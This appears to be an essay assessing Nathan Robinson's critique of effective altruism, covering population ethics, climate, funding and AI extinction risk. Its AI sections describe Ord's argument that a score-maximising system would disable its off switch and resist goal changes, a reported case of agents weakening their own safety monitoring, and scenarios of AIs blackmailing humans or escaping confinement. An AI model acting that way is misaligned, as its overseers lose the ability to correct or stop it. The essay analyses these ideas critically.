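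Robinson could reply that B and C are neither better than A, worse than A, nor exactly as good. We often can't rank two careers, and a slightly higher salary in one of them doesn't change that. In the same way, C can be better than B even though neither can be ranked against A.

This escapes the contradiction but creates another problem. Suppose Bob has a welfare of 80 in all three worlds, and that in a fourth world, D, he has 75 and Ann has 80. D is better than C, since Ann gains 10 and Bob loses only 5. If A were better than D, it would also be better than C, which neutrality denies. So D is no worse than A, even though Bob is worse off in D and everyone else in A is unaffected. Creating Ann has cancelled a harm to Bob, which someone who puts existing people first should not want.

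Robinson would do better to reply in terms of duties. Nobody has to create Ann, but anyone who does owes her the better life if they can provide it without sacrificing anything. The intuition he cites is about obligations, so he doesn't need to rank the three worlds. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* goes further and dismisses as empty the question of whether extra happy people are a moral gain.

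Neither reply removes every duty to the far future. Mogensen, in *What does the future ask of us?*, discusses the common belief that we have no reason to create happy people but strong reasons not to create miserable ones. Someone who believes this could still want to prevent a future full of misery. Greaves and MacAskill make a related point about AI. If a dictator used it to keep a regime in power for thousands of years, a huge population would exist either way, but the regime would affect how well those people lived. Robinson can't call that concern alien to socialism. He would have to argue that the danger is unreal or that we can't do anything useful about it.

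Preventing extinction may matter a great deal even if only people alive today count. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, and $1 billion spent on AI safety removes 1% of that risk, or one chance in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the spending would save 80,000 lives in expectation, while the same money spent on malaria nets would save 250,000. But the two are about equal if the risk is 0.3%. If it is 5%, the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers that the paper cites, the AI safety spending would save four million lives in expectation. These estimates all depend on the guess that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. Robinson's ethics therefore support putting malaria first only if the risk is small or money does little to reduce it.

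### Climate change

80,000 Hours ranked climate change below its top priorities partly because it was less neglected, and partly because they thought even 13 degrees of warming probably wouldn't directly kill everyone. Someone who cares only about people alive today could still accept the first reason.

Robinson answers sarcastically that other people clearly have the problem under control. He asserts that the claims about climate science are incorrect, without identifying an error or citing evidence. He makes a better argument in a note, where he complains that 80,000 Hours asks what difference one person makes and so steers people away from projects where many people could make a huge difference together.

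Neglectedness is most useful as a guide where each extra person achieves less than the one before. That may be true of research grants, but a strike can fail with a hundred workers and succeed with a thousand. A large total climate budget is also a poor measure of how neglected political work is, because money for wind farms doesn't replace a campaign against a new pipeline. Robinson would still need to show that climate campaigns could use more people than they have, and he doesn't try to show this.

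He also quotes Bostrom's argument that economic growth will far outweigh the losses from warming, since world output per person rose by about 860% over the twentieth century. But average output can rise while a farmer on a flooded delta loses everything. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* stresses that the damage falls disproportionately on racialised and Indigenous groups, which is a reason to act even if humanity as a whole is certain to survive.

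### Where the money and careers go

Spending on global health has not collapsed, as it should have if longtermism had driven out concern for the living. GiveWell approved $418 million in grants in its 2025 grantmaking year, and malaria was its largest area. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the foundation directed over $1 billion in 2025, a rise of more than 50%. Over $400 million of its grants that year went to improving the lives of people and farm animals, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

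In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a one-off surge. It also launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries cope with falling aid.

AI spending is harder to estimate. Greaves and MacAskill put the foundation's AI budget at under $30 million a year around 2020. Subtracting the health and animal grants from the 2025 total leaves roughly $600 million for everything else, including AI, biosecurity and economic policy. AI could therefore have received more than health or much less. Coefficient Giving has since announced that it is "urgently scaling" its work on AI and biosecurity. AI and health spending also overlap. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving programme worth $10–30 million on how advanced AI will affect health in poorer countries.

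These totals show that the movement has not abandoned the world's poor, but we can't tell from them how much more it would have given if nobody had worried about extinction. Spending on malaria also doesn't help with the problems Robinson lists, such as housing costs and immigration jails.

His charge is stronger when applied to careers. 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of highly advanced AI go well. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, had already moved from global poverty to AI because he thought the stakes were so high, though he told readers that helping low-income people was still "one of the best things to work on".

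## Is the danger from AI a speculation that distracts from real harms?

Robinson saw Karnofsky's move from poverty to AI as a sign of how far effective altruism had lost its way. Karnofsky had written that AI could produce a future like the *Terminator* films. In *Defective Altruism*, Robinson summarises the argument that machines will match human intelligence as computing power grows, then improve themselves until they can outwit us, and that we won't be able to stop them if we have programmed them badly. He admits he finds it hard to present this argument fairly because he thinks it is so "unpersuasive and stupid".

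His objections run roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has shown that anyone can build a superintelligence, whereas the physicists who believed in the atomic bomb could explain how it would work.
2. More computing power doesn't produce understanding.
3. The scenarios that Ord and Karnofsky describe are dystopian fiction.
4. The probabilities people attach to these scenarios are hunches made to look like science.
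5. The fear distracts from what computers will really do to people, through weapons, policing, fakes and lost jobs.

Robinson expected readers to object that he was no expert, so he quoted the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who has an engineering doctorate from Stanford and left Google in a dispute over a paper about how its AI projects could reinforce injustice. When Robinson told her he was sceptical about a "hypothetical superintelligent computer monster", she replied that he was correct and that "what they're selling is bullshit". The dangers she named were the use of AI to make oil and gas companies more efficient, to carry out predictive policing, and to kill people remotely. Her opinion deserves weight, especially on present uses of AI, but it can't settle whether superintelligence is possible. Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher, takes the opposite view in *Human Compatible*,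 which Robinson cites.

### The missing blueprint

Asking for a mechanism is reasonable, but physicists didn't have one for the atomic bomb at first either. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 without knowing of any element that would sustain it. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States dropped the bomb. Anyone who had waited for a demonstration would have had little time to prepare.

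AI developers also don't need a blueprint for each ability. The journalist Garrison Lovely explains the method to Robinson in the interview *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* Engineers feed data into a many-layered network, which adjusts itself so that its outputs better fit the data. Training a network to predict the next word let them use enormous amounts of unlabelled text. Since 2012 they have added more chips and data and improved the algorithms.

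In 2022 it was uncertain how far AI would advance. Robinson laughed at 80,000 Hours for citing software that drew better and better cats in hoodies. He also quoted the computer scientist Erik J. Larson, who said researchers had "no clue" how to build what the futurists called imminent. Many specialists were still doubtful years later. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites a March 2025 report in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

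Progress since then has been very fast. The research group METR measures the length of tasks that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* puts this length for coding at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023 and 40 minutes in 2024. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

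Robinson compared AI to a pocket calculator, which beats humans at arithmetic without becoming dangerous. But a calculator follows a procedure that somebody else worked out, and AI has now found a procedure of its own in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving a large class of problems thought to have no efficient solution. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

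These results overturn Robinson's suggestion that the trend told us little about what machines would come to do. They don't show that superintelligence is close. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a 50% success rate is poor for many jobs. Mathematicians can also check a proof, while nobody can check a plan for running a country in the same way. (Robinson's own forecasts were too cautious as well. In 2022 he expected convincing new Beatles songs "within decades", and about two years later he told Lovely that music generators could already produce recordings indistinguishable from those of the 1920s.)

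Robinson's second objection holds in a narrower form. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine replacing every neuron in a brain with a digital one, and said the resulting mind would be no different. Robinson points out that this assumes what it is meant to prove, that machines can do everything neurons do. He is right, but the thought experiment is about consciousness, and a machine could be dangerous without being conscious.

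The linguist Emily Bender makes a more developed version of the objection. She, Gebru and two others wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", and Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn meaning. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* replies that this is a philosophical definition that no improvement in performance could refute. Even if Bender is right, her view offers little reassurance about what such programs can do, because a program may fail her test for understanding and still find a flaw in a bank's security.

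### Ord's argument about the off switch

Robinson quotes a passage from Ord's *The Precipice* about why an intelligent system would resist being turned off, and says it reads like creative fiction. However realistic a portrait is, he writes, it doesn't develop a mind of its own and hop out of the frame. But Ord doesn't suppose that the machine comes to life, and he says that fear and resentment would play no part in its resistance.

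Suppose a system scores 100 points for finishing a job and 50 if its operators stop it halfway, and it estimates a one in ten chance that they will. Its expected score is 95 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50). If disabling the off switch loses the system one point, its expected score is 99 instead, so a system that only maximizes its expected score will disable the switch. Ord says the same reasoning would lead it to resist changes to its goal, since with a new goal it would achieve less of its current one, and to acquire money and computers, which help with almost any goal.

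The designers could instead award 100 points whenever they stop the system. Its expected score would then be 100 if it left the switch alone and 99 if it tampered. That solves the problem in the example, but the designers would have to set the right award for every kind of interference. If the award were slightly too large, the system would score higher by getting itself stopped.

A better objection, which Robinson doesn't make, is that real systems may not pursue one score regardless of the consequences. Today's chatbots learn from human writing, and then from training that rewards answers people prefer, and it isn't obvious that this produces a system of that kind.

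In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. An agent that weakens a safeguard while carrying out its instructions is doing something like what Ord predicted, so Robinson can no longer treat the whole idea as fiction.

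Agents that weaken their monitoring are still a long way from causing extinction. A system would need a dangerous goal that lasted long enough for it to plan, and it would have to hide that goal, find a way to kill billions of people, and defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Karnofsky fills in some of these steps from imagination in his story of AIs that bribe or blackmail human allies into setting up an "AI headquarters", and the agents' behavior doesn't show that the other steps would happen.

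In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who sues AI companies over copyright, makes a similar distinction. He discusses an op-ed about rogue AIs that hack their way out of confinement and design a supervirus. He says the hacking is already happening, but calls the focus on such scenarios the "Skynet fallacy" because they frighten people without showing what policies to change. He expects a catastrophe to come from an AI that doesn't do what its makers intend (a failure of alignment), not from a malignant one. Ord would agree, since the machine he describes isn't malignant either. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, likewise says that none of AI's multiplying problems involves a "digital demon". That is true so far, but it doesn't count against Ord's argument, which doesn't assume malice.

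### Made-up probabilities

Robinson imagines a believer who concedes there may be only a 2 percent chance of disaster and then asks whether we want to take that chance. He thinks such numbers are meaningless and cover up the lack of a theory.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog answers Robinson in *Nathan Robinson’s Primary Argument Against AI Risk*. The blogger argues that if most astronomers expected aliens with unpredictable goals to arrive in fifty years, we would start preparing even though nobody could calculate the odds of a bad outcome. The blogger thinks that even a 20% chance of superintelligence would deserve serious attention. This reply is good but limited. Declining to name a probability doesn't make it zero, and ignoring a danger also relies on a guess about how likely it is.

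But the same post illustrates Robinson's complaint. It quotes a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of a bad outcome at 10% and of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction, at 5%. Later it gives "the mean expert prediction" of AI wiping us out as 10%. Also, astronomers can track an approaching object, while AI researchers have no record of forecasting extinctions.

How much this matters depends on what somebody proposes to do. Legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies has few drawbacks, so even a small and vague probability is enough to justify it. Moving a career or $1 billion away from malaria would lead to more deaths, and the expected-value calculation can change completely with the probability one chooses. Robinson later accepted the first part of this reasoning, telling Lovely that there are "few downsides to taking safety seriously", because if the risks never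 materialise, so much the better. Lovely replied that the companies do claim a large downside, losing a race with China.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues that the danger is real without relying on a forecast. Several chief executives have said they intend to build something that surpasses humanity in every way, and the article calls this "ludicrously dangerous" whether or not doom is certain. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport shares Robinson's disbelief but still wants intervention against the laboratories, partly because he is alarmed that their staff seem willing to take a risk they believe is real.

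### The harms Robinson called real

The list of dangers that Robinson did take seriously has held up well, though the evidence about AI's part in them is uneven.

The most disturbing example comes from war. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

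Robinson had written about drone swarms that choose their own targets. Maven, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, is closer to Gebru's warning about remote killing, because Anthropic says a human makes the final decision. Lovely noted that in Gaza, Israel's use of a target-generating program called Lavender had accompanied a massive increase in civilian deaths, but he thought those deaths might well have happened with any system. Likewise, people could have bombed the school in Minab from an old map without any AI. AI clearly speeds up targeting, though. If one team checks 1,000 targets in a day, one after another, it has less than a minute and a half for each.

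The evidence on jobs is weaker. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers name AI only as a possible cause. AI probably didn't start the decline, since in 2023 it could handle only coding tasks of about four minutes, but it may well be prolonging the decline now.

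Fakes have caused harm that is easier to trace. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. The same year, the engineering firm Arup confirmed that fraudsters had used fake voices and images against it. They had persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million after a video call with imitation colleagues. Metz had warned of other kinds of forgery that use the same technology.

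### Does one fear crowd out the other?

None of this proves that worrying about extinction makes people neglect the other harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various AI risks concerned them.

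The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. In every group, people worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which the public has only so much concern, and more worry about catastrophe leaves less for immediate harms.

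Robinson, though, mostly feared that bright young idealists would "fritter their lives away" on an "imaginary future death-robot" when they could be organising for housing or labour rights. A career or foundation grant devoted to AI risk can't also go to those causes. The experiments can't measure that kind of competition, because participants only read headlines and answered questions, without having to divide their time or money between causes.

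Speculation about AI could also distract lawmakers. Merchant (2026) writes in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* that Anthropic has been promoting a federal bill that would let the government block an AI model only if it poses an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. A company could comply with the bill while its products put illustrators out of work or helped the police arrest the wrong people. Merchant thinks Anthropic's own staff and executives drummed up the fears the bill addresses.

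This supports Robinson, but only if Congress treats such a bill as the whole of AI policy. A law against catastrophes doesn't stop anyone from passing another about fakes. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why anyone should panic when the government could just use existing laws. They also suspect that the real reason for a slowdown could be the companies' enormous spending, not safety.

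### Robinson after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after Robinson's essay came out. In March 2023 an essay that appears to be his, Jacobin's *The Problem With AI Is the Problem With Capitalism*, described image generators as astonishing and apparently "genuinely creative". That is quite a change from *Defective Altruism*, which says a core property of AI is that it's unintelligent. The Jacobin essay warns of economic harm, because people who live by selling a skill will suffer when its price collapses. In a different economy, it argues, the same machines could free them from drudgery.

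Robinson remained scornful of warnings about extinction for a while. When Lovely promoted an article defending a socialist form of longtermism, Robinson replied that the AI part sounded like science fiction, the remark that provoked Bentham's Bulldog.

His tone was very different when he interviewed Lovely for *Current Affairs* in late 2024, after California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some catastrophic damage. Robinson said that even sceptics must concede "enormous risks", and that the open question was whether the risk was massive or colossal. He said he now understood better than before ChatGPT why somebody would pay so much attention to the subject. He worried that AI could give one malicious person the equivalent of thousands of scientists, and that armies would order humanoid robots to exterminate villages. When Lovely called an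 agreement between the United States and China somewhat utopian, Robinson objected that the Cold War powers had managed to control their arms.

Robinson stopped short of saying that AI might cause extinction. Lovely compared humanity to an anthill that a superintelligence might flood to build a hydroelectric dam, without caring whether we were there. Robinson agreed that the danger was "quite real" and that finding a safe path was urgent, but he didn't endorse this scenario or take back what he had written in 2022. Still, his position had changed substantially. He had demanded proof before anyone panicked about monsters under the bed, and he now treated uncertainty about how capable AI would become as a reason for the state to act.

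Robinson earlier delighted in AI pictures of cars in the style of Gaudí, but Current Affairs has since taken a hard line on using the technology. In *Why We're Banning AI*, the magazine commits to remaining "handmade" and urges readers to make sure that every publication they support does the same. Its stated aim is to protect human thought and creativity.

### The quarrel on the left

Lovely accepts much of Robinson's politics but reaches the opposite conclusion about where the Left should put its attention. In the interview he argues that companies will neglect safety research, which costs money and time, and race to build powerful systems that act on their own, which are profitable. This should be familiar to a socialist who knows how oil companies pass their costs on to everybody else. His example is a team that OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out within four years how to control a superintelligent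 system. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had at the time, but disbanded the team about a year later and, according to one report, never delivered the full 20%.

Lovely also addresses the common suspicion that executives talk about extinction to advertise their products. He thinks there is some truth in it, but points out that Sam Altman joked before founding OpenAI that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and has talked much less about such risks as his company has grown richer. If the talk were mainly advertising, one would expect more of it now.

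Bregman, the Dutch historian, is harsher and compares left-wing dismissal of AI to right-wing denial of climate change. He overstates some of his evidence. He says that AI is "improving itself now" because it writes more than 90% of the code inside leading laboratories, but later acknowledges that every step forward still requires humans. His most serious warnings don't depend on AI rebelling against humans. He cites a test in which ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on laboratory procedures in their own field. He also fears that rulers who no longer need people's labour or taxes will stop listening to them, as often happens in states that depend on oil revenue. Robinson could accept both warnings without changing his mind about superintelligence.

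Other left-wing writers haven't changed their views. According to Salon (2026), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow tells readers in his book to stop repeating that AI will one day be smarter than humans, and he wants to pop the AI bubble and salvage what is useful. An article in Transformer calls it puzzling that such critics say AI can't do people's jobs and also that bosses will use it to replace them. The two claims are compatible, since a manager can replace a good worker with a bad program. But the article is right that people who expect the technology to fail have little reason to plan for its success. It also gives some understandable reasons for distrust, including the industry's years of enthusiasm for cryptocurrency and the oddity of executives building something they say could destroy the world.

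The two sides are closer on remedies. Sirota (2026), a left-wing journalist, calls corruption the "real" existential risk, because companies may have bought enough politicians to block effective liability laws. Lovely also favours liability, as well as whistleblower protection, and both would help whether the danger is a rogue system or a biased one. However, he thinks the deeper cause of dangerous haste is competition in general, between countries as well as companies. If he is right, replacing capitalism in the United States would remove one source of pressure, but a socialist government would still have its own reasons to race China.
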